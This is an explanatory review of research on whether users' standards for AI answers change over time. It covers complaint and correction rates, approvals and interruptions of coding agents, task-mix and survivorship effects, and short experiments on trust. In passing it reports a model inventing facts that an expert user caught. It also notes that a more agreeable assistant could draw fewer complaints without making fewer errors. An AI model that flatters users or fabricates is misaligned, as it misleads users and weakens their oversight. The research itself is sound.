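Liu and colleagues' next experiment suggests that many complaints ask for something the first message didn't. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to LMSYS prompts that had drawn complaints, once from the original prompt alone and once with the complaint as well. Another model then scored the answers. The answer that used the complaint won 19% of the time when the scoring model was given only the original prompt, and 48% of the time when it was also given the complaint. Answers that met these new requests apparently fitted the first message less well.

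A complaint can also be wrong. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked the facts in a small set of conversations and found that 9 of the 12 responses with factual claims contained an error. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept challenging the model until he or she caught it inventing something. Another dismissed accurate answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. Both would appear in a log as dissatisfied users pushing back.

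### The AI Fluency Index

The *AI Fluency Index*, which Anthropic (2026) published in February, measures how people work with Claude. It covers 9,830 conversations from one week in January. Eleven classifiers each recorded whether users showed a particular behaviour, such as checking facts or questioning Claude's reasoning.

In 85.7% of the conversations, users built on earlier exchanges to refine their work instead of accepting the first response and moving on. The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, which excluded anyone who accepted the first answer and left. The figure therefore doesn't show that most users are demanding.

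The conversations with refinement were 5.6 times as likely as the others to include questions about Claude's reasoning, and 4 times as likely to include a user pointing out missing context. Anthropic suggests that people stay in the conversation and treat the first response as a starting point. But refinement may not cause these behaviors. A difficult task could lead to more refinement and more questions, and a longer conversation gives a user more chances to ask questions or point out missing context.

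The finding that comes closest to showing falling standards concerns the 12.3% of conversations in which Claude produced code, a document, an interactive tool or something similar. Users in these conversations were more likely than in others to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points) and specify a format (14.5), but less likely to point out missing context (5.2), check facts (3.7) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (3.1).

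Anthropic offers several explanations. Polished work may look finished, so people see no need to question it. Accuracy may matter less for some of these tasks, such as designing the look of an app. People may also be checking the work where Anthropic can't see them, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

The figures also aren't adjusted for how many errors Claude made. If its code contained fewer mistakes than its other answers, users would have had less to question. Because the data come from a single week, they can't show whether anyone's behaviour changed.

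Anthropic said it planned to compare new users with experienced ones, but as of December 2026 it does not appear to have published that comparison for these behaviours. The nearest analysis is in its March report on the economic effects of Claude, which found that longer-standing users were more likely to get successful responses (Anthropic, 2026). This finding does not show whether they check the responses more carefully.

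### Comparing corrections with errors

As the student's case showed, corrections can fall simply because there are fewer errors to correct. Suppose a company samples 1,500 answers in January and another 1,500 in June, and an independent audit finds errors in 20% of the January answers and 10% of the June answers. If users challenge half the errors in both months, corrections fall from 10% of answers to 5% without any drift.

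If corrections fall to 3% instead, users have gone from correcting 50% of errors to correcting 30%. If corrections fall only to 7%, users are now correcting 70% of errors, and they may have become more demanding or better at spotting mistakes.

A drop to 30% could mean that users have lowered their standards, but it could also mean that the errors are harder to see. In the next table, a new model has eliminated most of the obvious errors but none of the subtle ones.

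| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors challenged | 140 of 200 (70%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Subtle errors challenged | 10 of 100 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| All errors challenged | 150 of 300 (50%) | 45 of 150 (30%) |

Users respond to each kind of error exactly as they did before. The overall rate falls only because subtle errors now make up two-thirds of the total instead of one-third. Auditors should therefore record how visible and how serious each error is, and researchers should compare rates only between errors that are similar in both respects.

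#### How measurement errors imitate drift

The audit itself can create a false drop in the share of errors that users challenge. Suppose users consistently challenge half of all real errors, but the auditors also wrongly flag 5% of correct answers, which no user challenges. In January, the auditors would flag 300 real errors and 60 correct answers, and users would seem to challenge 42% of errors. In June, they would flag 150 real errors and about 68 correct answers, and the rate would be 34%. This bias grows as assistants improve, because real errors become rarer and false alarms make up more of what the auditors flag.

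The classifier that looks for corrections can also distort the comparison. If it finds 40% of them in both months, it underestimates both correction rates but gets their ratio right. But users may change how they complain, and the classifier may then find a smaller share of corrections. The student, for example, might learn to ask "What happens to missing scores?" instead of writing "that's wrong". If the classifier found 40% of 150 corrections in January and 24% of 75 in June, it would count 60 and then 18. It would report the same counts if it still found 40% in June and the real number had fallen from 150 to 45. People should therefore label a new sample of messages in each period, just as experts need to grade a new sample of answers.

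#### What real users challenge

*SWE-Together* (2026) used a simulated user to supervise all the coding agents it compared. Agents that performed better received far fewer corrections, although the simulated user had no months of experience with them that could have lowered its standards. But real people may respond less strongly to quality. Huang compared real WildChat users with a simulator based on a GPT model and found that the simulator was much more likely to dispute an assistant that was wrong.

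Of the available data, Huang's figures for the real users come closest to measuring how often people correct an assistant's errors in ordinary chat. The study used conversations in which the assistant explicitly agreed or disagreed with a position the user had stated. An LLM judged whether the assistant was right, and another classifier checked whether the user's next message disputed or doubted the assistant's response.

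| | Users who pushed back when the assistant was right | Users who pushed back when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant disagreed with the user | 19% | 24% |
| Assistant agreed with the user | 7% | 12% |

Whether the assistant agreed with the user made a difference of about 12 points, compared with about 5 points in each row for whether it was right. So an assistant that became more agreeable could receive fewer complaints even if it made as many mistakes as before and users' standards hadn't changed. Studies of corrections over time should account for changes in how often assistants agree with users.

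The percentages are uncertain because they leave out people who didn't reply and the classifier probably missed many objections. When a different model judged 150 of the disagreements, users pushed back 14% of the time when the assistant was right and 27% when it was wrong, a larger gap. However, the two judges' agreement about which positions were correct was only 0.52. These errors are also unusual in that the assistant was disagreeing with the user, whereas an assistant that wrongly agrees is repeating a mistake the user has already made.

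A user who doesn't correct an error may still have noticed it. In the planted-mistake experiment in *Is That Clear?*, participants named the mistake in 38% of faulty responses but later reported having noticed it in 50%. When the assistant had first asked clarifying questions, the figures were 30% and 40%. If their reports are accurate, about a quarter of the errors people noticed would not appear as corrections in a log, though some participants may have overstated what they noticed. When participants only suspected that something was wrong, they usually went along with the response.

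### Approving and interrupting coding agents

Coding agents leave a fuller record because users can approve or refuse individual actions and stop the agent while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

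Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, which suggests they had not simply become less vigilant. Anthropic attributes this to users moving from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when needed. Someone who reviews every action in advance can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt.

Neither trend directly measures users' standards. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some people may have taken time to find the setting they preferred. Experienced users may also have taken on harder tasks that needed more guidance. People also interrupt for many reasons. In 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

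Data on Anthropic's own staff are unusual in covering both the quality of the assistant's work and how often users intervened. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff may well have intervened less because the agent needed less help. But Claude itself judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and without a count of the remaining errors, nobody can tell whether the staff also missed more errors.

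*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) provides independent data from almost 18,000 sessions by open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted 4.5% of turns. The interruption rate was stable over the eight months of the study, even as the share of sessions in which an agent wrote virtually all the code rose from under 20% to over 50%, which suggests that these developers kept supervising their agents.

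When agents wrote virtually all the code in a session, users kept 65% of what the agent produced, compared with 56% when people and agents both contributed. But a program that scans for security weaknesses found 0.47 new ones per 1,000 lines in the agent-written sessions and 0.15 in the sessions where both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that users might keep more code because it suits their needs better or because they examine it less. The security results make the second explanation more plausible but don't prove it. The two kinds of session may have involved different people and projects, and a weakness in a weekend project may not matter to its owner.

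Approval rates also depend heavily on what the user is approving. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests to take individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. People who click through routine requests may still be demanding about the direction of the work. The 97% approval rate might also be appropriate, since most of the requests were probably safe.

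Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers to find out whether people catch dangerous requests. The experiment replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This measures how often testers correct a seeded error, and the rate appears to fall with use. But the decline happened within single sessions, so it may reflect tiredness or habit that would disappear by the next morning. Testers who got through 50 requests may also have been less careful from the start. They were not doing their own work and had little to lose by approving a bad command. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

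That check became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, so a later fall in manual refusals could reflect the new setting rather than a change in the users. Researchers could compare people who stay in the same mode, but those who deliberately return to manual approval are probably more cautious than most users.

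## How changing tasks and departing users can imitate drift

A monthly satisfaction or correction rate is an average over the tasks people requested that month and the users who were still active. A change in either can shift the rate even if every user's standard stays the same.

Suppose an assistant satisfies people 60% of the time when they ask for code and 90% of the time when they look up a fact. In January half the requests are for code, so overall satisfaction is 75%. By June only 30% are for code, which raises overall satisfaction to 81% even though the assistant is no better at either task and its users are no easier to please.

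The mix of users can change too. Suppose half of an assistant's users are strict and accept 50% of its answers, while the other half are lenient and accept 80%. Together they accept 65%. Over six months, half the strict users leave, but only a tenth of the lenient ones do. For every 50 strict users who remain, there are now 90 lenient ones, so acceptance rises to 69%.

A shift in the mix of tasks can also hide a real change. If users became slightly harder to please, and satisfaction fell to 58% for code and 88% for look-ups, the new task mix would still lift the June average to 79%. A company that looked only at the average would think its users were happier, although they were less happy with both kinds of answer.

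### How quickly the task mix moves

In January, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude had succeeded at 78% of requests for help with everyday personal tasks and 61% of software development requests. In June, Anthropic reported that personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. If people made only those two kinds of request, and the personal share rose from 35% on Friday to 50% on Saturday, Claude's success rate would rise by about 2.5 points. Single events can change the mix of requests much more. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

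Seasonal shifts are harder to spot. Anthropic's *Learning curves* (March 2026) reports that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on the company's Claude.ai website between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. Personal use rose from 35% to 42%.

People also choose tasks they expect the assistant to do well. The January report points out that if users avoid tasks they expect to fail, the success rate will overstate what the model can do. The graduate student might learn that the assistant draws good graphs but handles complicated statistical models badly, and so ask only for graphs. She would then accept a larger share of its answers without having lowered her standard.

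### Twelve thousand Copilot users

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used 2024 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot to examine whether trends across a whole population of users reflect changes in individuals. To find people who were probably new, they excluded anyone who had used Copilot between January and March, then followed those who first appeared between April and September. Frequent users are rare, so they sampled about 250 people for each number of active days, from 1 up to 50 or more. The sample contained 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations. They tracked changes in overall Copilot use with a separate sample of about 1,000 conversations a day.

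They divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. Individuals changed very little. Their messages became 6% to 10% more complex, measured by sentence length, and task completion rose by 0% to 2%. Changes in the whole population over the same period were about three times as large, and differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large.

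Conversations got longer across Copilot as a whole but shorter among moderately active users. Simple look-ups fell from 62% of all conversations to 49%, mainly because different people were joining rather than because existing users were learning to ask for more. When Hicke and Tomlinson grouped light users by the date they started, the later starters were already behaving differently.

Heavy users also differed from light users from the beginning. People active on 26 or more days completed more of their tasks than people active on ten or fewer, by 3.6 percentage points for look-ups and 19.3 for summaries. Without the individual histories, a researcher could easily conclude that practice had made heavy users more successful.

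The completion figures are the weakest part of the study. GPT-4o-mini labelled each task as complete or incomplete, and the two researchers checked it by labelling 300 conversations. They agreed with each other on only 62% (a kappa of 0.25). The model's labels matched one researcher's on 52% (0.29) and the other's on 39% (0.12). The researchers had deliberately included many conversations that the model had labelled incomplete, and they estimate that agreement on ordinary conversations would be 72% and 81%. Many of the disagreements concerned conversations with no real task, such as one where the user wrote only "Hi". The researchers therefore treat completion as a sign of how concrete a request was, so the small rise may only mean that people stated more clearly what they wanted.

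Hicke and Tomlinson did not measure users' standards, answer accuracy or how often users challenged errors, and they say that their measures don't fully capture satisfaction. Someone can keep making the same requests in the same words while accepting worse answers. The averages could also hide people who changed in opposite directions. But if acceptance rose across all of a company's users, one of the first explanations to check would be that different people had started using the assistant.

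### How unusual WildChat is

Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on WildChat, the public collection that Shi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Huang used to study feedback. They warn that WildChat users are not typical. These users reached free GPT models through Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers. Among the least active users, 14.5% of WildChat conversations were about programming and 21.6% were about creative writing, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% of Copilot conversations. As a group, WildChat users most resembled the heaviest Copilot users.

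In the full version of WildChat, 39% of the entries begin with a long passage that appears in at least 100 of them, as happens when a program sends thousands of requests from one template. These entries aren't really conversations. Nine of the ten most common templates surged after August 2024, so Hicke and Tomlinson left out everything after that month. A researcher who kept the later data might well find that complaints had become rarer, because a larger share of the entries would come from programs rather than from people who might complain.

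WildChat also has no user accounts, so researchers have to treat each scrambled internet address as one person, even though people may share an address or use several. If a strict user of a shared address left and a lenient user replaced them, the log would appear to show one person whose standards had fallen.

None of this makes the earlier findings wrong, but the share of ordinary users who complain about an error could be quite different from the share in WildChat.

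### Why long-standing Claude users succeed more often

*Learning curves* compares users of different tenure in a week of Claude.ai conversations from February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than everyone else. The 10% higher success rate in Anthropic's summary is a relative difference. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) reproduces a table with success rates of 66.7% for newer users' conversations and 73.1% for long-standing users'.

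To check whether the long-standing users were bringing easier tasks, Anthropic compared the two groups within narrowly defined tasks, such as financial analysis of a specific company. The gap shrank to about 3 points, or about 4 when Anthropic also accounted for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, coursework or personal use. So differences in tasks explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

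Long-standing users may have learned to get more out of Claude, as Anthropic suggests. But the data don't include people who signed up a year earlier and then stopped using it, and those who stayed may always have been the more successful users.

The whole gap could arise because less successful users are more likely to leave. Suppose half of newcomers have conversations that succeed 57% of the time, the other half have conversations that succeed 77% of the time, and nobody improves. The average for newcomers is 67%. If a quarter of the first group and three-quarters of the second are still there after six months, the average among those who remain is 72%.

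Those departure rates are invented, but fast turnover is common. *State of AI* (2026) studied OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models, and found that most groups of new users shrank rapidly. It tracked each model's users separately, so some who left had probably switched to another model. Some also came back a few months later.

People who leave also tend to differ from those who stay. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno found in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) that WildChat users whose early requests were more varied kept using the service longer. An increase of 0.1 in their measure of variety was associated with 50% to 80% more days of use. Trying many things early may help people find a reason to stay, or it may just reflect enthusiasm. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, people who used ChatGPT daily were more satisfied than less frequent users (3.89 versus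 3.28). However, the less frequent group had only 25 people, and satisfied people presumably use ChatGPT more.

The newcomers to Claude may also have been unusual. The trade publication PPC Land reports that Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising brought in many first-time users around the time of the sample. Early adopters may have been more technical from the start. Anthropic acknowledges both this possibility and survivorship.

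In the Copilot study, heavy users were more successful from the beginning and individuals barely improved, which is another reason for caution. The two studies cover different products and years and define success differently, so nobody can subtract one result from the other. Still, experience may account for only a small part of the gap between Claude's users.

### Could an undemanding user look successful?

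Anthropic's January report defines task success as Claude's assessment of whether it completed the task. Anthropic compared this measure with a human researcher's judgement on a small set of conversations with user feedback. Anthropic intended the measure to show correctly which tasks succeed more often, and warns against treating the figures as exact.

Claude sees the user's reactions when it makes this assessment, so the user's standard could influence the result, as it could with any judge that reads more than the answer. A user who asks for less also sets an easier goal.

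Anthropic's report doesn't test this interpretation, but the effect could be large enough to matter. Suppose that 30% of answers contain an error, for newer and long-standing users alike, and that Claude recognizes every error a user challenges and 40% of the others. If newer users challenge half the errors, Claude will judge 79% of their conversations successful. If long-standing users challenge only 30% of the errors, Claude will judge 83% of theirs successful. This gap is about as large as the one Anthropic found with all its controls, but here it comes entirely from long-standing users challenging fewer errors.

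Other results in *Learning curves* make this explanation less likely. Long-standing users worked back and forth with Claude more often and were less likely to hand over a task with little discussion, which one would not expect of undemanding people. But someone can ask for five rounds of changes to a graph and never check the numbers behind it. Anthropic could test the explanation by removing users' reactions from the transcripts and having Claude judge the edited versions. If the gap shrank, the reactions would account for part of it.

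### Holding the task mix fixed

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that nobody designs chat logs to reveal causes. Researchers therefore have to adjust for changes in tasks and users, and every adjustment relies on an assumption.

The simplest adjustment is to calculate what satisfaction would have been if the task mix had not changed. If wₖ is the share of requests of kind k in a chosen mix, and sₖ is the satisfaction rate for that kind in a given month, the adjusted rate is

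Σ wₖsₖ.

In the first example, the rates in June are still 60% for code and 90% for look-ups. Weighting them equally, as in January's mix, gives an adjusted rate of 75%, the same as in January, so the apparent improvement disappears. Sharma and colleagues took a related approach and looked for changes within individual topics.

Outsiders can make this adjustment for Claude's success rate, because Anthropic's *Data Documentation* lists success figures for individual tasks. But it lists nothing about tenure or individual users, so outsiders can't adjust the rates of newer and long-standing users separately. The adjustment also requires categories that stay the same from one report to the next. Business Data Solutions notes that the March report used a newer edition of the US occupational classification than earlier reports, so some tasks may have changed category only because the classification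 changed.

The adjustment assumes that requests within each category stay equally difficult. Anthropic's January report warns that people may respond to a better model by bringing it harder versions of similar tasks. The student might move from fixing a missing bracket to fixing a whole analysis, and both could count as debugging. Her satisfaction might then stay flat even though the assistant had improved greatly. Narrower categories reduce this problem, but each contains fewer conversations, so the results are less precise.

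The choice of task mix can also determine whether overall satisfaction appears to rise or fall. Suppose satisfaction with code rises from 60% to 66% while satisfaction with look-ups falls from 90% to 88%. If each makes up half of requests, the overall rate rises from 75% to 77%. If code makes up only a tenth and look-ups the rest, the overall rate falls from 87% to about 86%. Both overall rates are valid, and researchers should report the rates for each kind of task alongside them.

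### Comparing people with themselves

Reweighting the tasks does not correct for changes in who uses the assistant. To correct for those, researchers can compare users with their earlier selves on the same kind of task, as in the ideal panel.

But this excludes everyone who didn't use the assistant for that kind of task in both periods. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of competitive programmers, used a similar rule. It required enough activity both before and after ChatGPT arrived, which cut the sample from 1,026 people to 447. The people removed had higher average programming ratings before ChatGPT than those who remained (1,932 against 1,802), so the remaining sample was not random.

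People may also stay because their standards have changed. Suppose that over six months, 40 of 100 users relax their standards and accept 10 percentage points more of the answers, while the other 60 don't change. The average rise across all 100 is 4 points. If a tenth of those who relaxed leave, along with half of those who didn't, 36 of the first group and 30 of the second remain, and their average rise is 5.5 points. That figure is correct for the people who stayed but exaggerates the change in the whole group.

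### Accounting for people who left

Ignoring users who leave can make a harmful change look beneficial. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) simulated a product change that made people click more at first but leave sooner. The change appeared to help in an ordinary short-term analysis, but it did more harm than good by a measure that also counted the lost users.

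One remedy is to give more weight to users who stayed but resemble those who left. In the example of strict and lenient users, half the strict users stayed, so each remaining one counts as two. Nine-tenths of the lenient users stayed, so each counts as 1.11. The weighted group again contains equal numbers of both, and acceptance returns to 65%.

This works only because someone recorded how strict each user was before anyone left. Real logs might contain earlier ratings, kinds of task and frequency of use, which researchers could use to estimate each person's chance of staying. They then have to assume that leavers would have later behaved like stayers with similar records. The data can't confirm this, because nobody can observe what the leavers would have done if they had stayed. If people leave just after an infuriating answer, and the log doesn't record their anger, the weights will be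 wrong.

Researchers can at least check who left. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) compared how many people dropped out of each group, when they left, and how they had differed from the other participants at the start. It found no significant difference in dropout rates between groups, but the odds of dropping out were about twice as high in one wave of recruits as in the other. In a small study, a difference of that size can be real without being statistically significant.

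Researchers can put bounds on the original group's acceptance rate without assuming anything about why people left. Suppose 200 users accept 65% of answers at the start, and the 140 who remain later accept 69%. The later rate for all 200 would be 48.5% if the 60 who left would accept nothing, and 78.5% if they would accept everything. The starting rate lies between these bounds, so acceptance in the original group might have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

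The range is 30 points wide because 30% of the users left. Researchers can narrow it by arguing that those users would accept, say, between 40% and 80% of answers, which gives a range of 60.5% to 72.5%. That is still too wide to detect a change of 4 points.

A company could do better by picking a random sample of departed users and paying them to judge a few more answers. In this example, they would accept 55%, and including them would bring the overall acceptance rate back to 65%. Those who agree to return may be less annoyed than those who refuse, but partial data is still better than a guess. Experiments can also lose participants before they begin, if some people refuse to work without AI.

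### Tenure, sign-up date and calendar time

Even complete data on every user would not solve the panel's problem of separating the effects of experience and calendar time. Sign-up date may also affect acceptance, and nobody can completely separate all three effects, because the current month is always the sign-up month plus the user's months of experience.

Suppose each month of tenure adds a points to acceptance, each later sign-up month adds b, and each calendar month adds c. Because calendar time is the sum of the other two, acceptance rises by

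(a + c) × tenure + (b + c) × sign-up month.

We can determine the two sums from the data, but not a, b and c individually. In the invented figures below, acceptance depends only on the current month.

| Signed up in | Acceptance in January | Acceptance in April | Acceptance in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60% | 63% | 66% |
| April | – | 63% | 66% |
| July | – | – | 66% |

The answers may have improved and the users may not have changed, but at least two other explanations fit every number in the table equally well.

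| Explanation | Effect of each month of tenure (a) | Effect of each later sign-up month (b) | Effect of each calendar month (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers improve | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Users become easier to please, and later users start out more lenient | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Answers improve quickly, users become more demanding, and later users start out stricter | −1 | −1 | +2 |

To separate the effects, researchers need information from outside the table or an assumption that one of the effects is zero. Collecting more conversations would not help. An audit can show how much the answers improved, which accounts for part of the calendar effect. If a lottery decided when each person got access, early and late starters should be alike, so b would be zero. Any difference between the two groups on the same day would then come from experience, as long as few people had left.

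The Copilot study has the same difficulty. Comparing people with their earlier selves estimates a + c, which was small, and comparing newcomers from different months estimates b + c, which was larger. Hicke and Tomlinson give the simplest explanation, that later newcomers differed from earlier ones and individuals hardly changed. But the numbers would also fit if changes to Copilot had made everyone's messages more complex while experience made them simpler by nearly as much. This seems less likely, though the dates alone can't rule it out.

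Model updates make drift even harder to measure, because a new model can improve the answers, encourage people to try harder tasks, bring back former users and attract new ones, all within a week. The sample for *Learning curves* coincided with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. If an update reaches everyone on the same day, researchers can recognize its immediate effect as a jump in every group, regardless of tenure. Slower effects are harder to recognize. For example, users might be delighted at first and gradually come to expect the new quality, so that acceptance jumps and then falls back. If the next update arrives before acceptance has settled, the effects of the two updates will overlap.

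Comparing only people who use the same model doesn't fully solve this, because users often choose their model. *Learning curves* found that paying users chose Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks but only 45% of educational ones. If people learn from experience when to switch models, comparing them within one model hides part of what they learned. But researchers who ignore the model may credit experience for better answers that users got by paying for a subscription.

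## Short experiments on what people accept after using AI

In chat logs, the answers, tasks and users can all change at once, but an experimenter can hold them fixed. In the simplest design, researchers randomly give half the participants good answers from an assistant and the other half poor ones. Everyone then sees the same test answer and says whether they would use it without changes. If the groups' acceptance rates differ by more than chance would explain, the earlier answers caused the difference.

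An experiment like this takes less than an hour and can show whether using an assistant changes what people accept. But people may accept more answers because they demand less or because they think the answers are better, so researchers also need to ask participants how good they think the answers are.

Nobody appears to have run exactly this experiment. In November, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) proposed a very similar one with a delayed follow-up. Several published experiments come close.

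### Good or bad answers first

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied an assistant's track record and then tested whether people followed its next piece of advice. Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with an LLM, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer.

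The table shows how often participants switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth round. The first row combines two experiments that used a question each participant was unsure about. The other rows come from a third experiment, which used the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Some participants in that experiment saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation.

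| Fifth question | Feedback, after four right answers | Feedback, after four wrong answers | No feedback, after four right answers | No feedback, after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, conversation | 95% | 61% | 90% | 89% |
| Confident, conversation | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
| Confident, hint only | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each round, an assistant's bad record made people much harder to persuade. Without that feedback, the record made no significant difference. In the experiment with unsure participants, those without feedback rated the consistently wrong assistant as mistaken more often than the consistently right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But they followed it just as readily.

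These results are about trust. Each question had one right answer, and someone who ignores the fifth piece of advice after seeing four mistakes is presumably still looking for that answer but has learned that this assistant is a poor guide to it. To detect a change in standards, researchers would need a test answer with a flaw that everyone can see, such as a graph with unlabelled axes, so that participants only have to decide whether the answer is good enough.

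The experiments also suggest that a short run of good answers can raise acceptance only a little. In a fourth experiment, people adopted the LLM's answer in 83% of disagreements in the first round, before it had a track record. After four correct answers, the rate was 90%, which was not a significant increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust starts high and is mostly lost rather than gained. Participants had presumably developed much of that trust by using other assistants, so a laboratory session cannot recreate a new user's first months.

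People may also respond to errors by using the assistant less. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI diagram generator that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and those who saw more errors used it less. Using it less is one way of rejecting poor answers, but here too the participants may only have changed their opinion of the tool.

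In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people judge 18 responses, which included true answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. People were more satisfied with the false answers than with the refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. So some people may be satisfied with an answer they partly doubt if the alternative is no answer. But people who saw refusals did not rate the assistant's other answers as more accurate than people who did not, so there was no sign that a frustrating experience made them judge accuracy more leniently.

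### One strong answer and fifteen months of them

Chen and colleagues tested the opposite possibility, that a good answer makes the next one look worse. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". The website picks the models, so visitors don't choose how good the answers they see before their next vote will be.

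In 916,214 votes, people were no harsher after seeing a stronger model in the previous comparison. When that model was rated 100 points higher, a gap at which the stronger of two models wins about 64% of the time, the share of "both are bad" votes was 0.1 percentage points lower, which could be chance. When the researchers compared votes by the same person, the verdict after a stronger model was slightly milder.

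Over months, however, the same voters became much harder to please. Chen and colleagues examined 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month, and by 1.9 points among voters seen over at least a month. The share averaged 17% overall. New voters were also harsher from the start than earlier new voters had been. In 2024, voters who chose a winner picked the stronger model as often at the end as at the start, so they had not become worse at telling good answers from bad.

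This is strong evidence that people's judgements of AI answers can become more demanding. The study used fixed models instead of an audit, but the questions could still vary. The voting log did not include the questions' text, so the researchers could adjust only for features such as language, topic and difficulty. Doing so barely changed the result. Voters may also have become better at spotting flaws rather than less willing to tolerate them. People who visit a website to judge models may also be fussier than people who need work done.

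If people's standards shift by small amounts over many encounters, finding no change in a short, single-session experiment does not rule out a large change over a year.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were given six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI, and the researchers had chosen questions that it almost always got wrong. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

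In the versions with payment, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 2 (repeat of 1) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 3, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 4, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
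| 4, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 5, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 5, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Participants who had AI gave fewer correct answers in total, so some must have abandoned answers they would have got right, rather than using the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge. They were also far more confident. In the third experiment, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 30 without AI and 76 with it. With payment, the averages were 38 and 74.

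Payment made people consult the AI less when they had the choice, and they answered more questions correctly. In the last two experiments, it also raised the share of questions that people with AI declined to answer by about 6 percentage points. But under the payment rule, people should answer only if they have a better than 50% chance of being right. In the fourth experiment, the group with AI would have lost an average of about 6 cents per question, compared with half a cent for the group without it.

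#### Lower standard or misplaced trust?

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people set a lower bar for replying when a fluent answer is at hand. Misplaced trust in that answer fits the confidence ratings at least as well. A participant who would decline to answer when 30% sure of the turtle's colour could keep the same standard and still have good reason to answer when 76% sure. If her standard had fallen, she would submit answers that she still doubted.

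Researchers could separate the two by comparing people who are equally confident. Suppose that, without AI, people who are 30% sure decline half the time. If people with AI who are also 30% sure decline only a tenth of the time, they are accepting answers that others with the same doubts would reject. But people without AI declined less often in the experiment that asked about confidence than in the others, perhaps because the question encouraged them to guess. To test this, researchers could ask a random half of participants about their confidence and check whether the other half behave differently.

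Marcoccia and colleagues do not establish which mechanism explains their results. People might trust the AI, feel that answering takes less effort, or fail to notice their own uncertainty after reading a fluent reply. The experiments also did not test people on new questions without the AI, so they measure what people do with an answer in front of them rather than the effect of earlier answers.

#### Cognitive surrender

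Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people deliberately hand over part of a task but still judge the result. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. An assistant gave either the right answer or the tempting one, at random.

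In the first experiment, people without AI solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong, although they consulted it only about half the time. When they did, they followed right advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time. Access to the assistant raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers.

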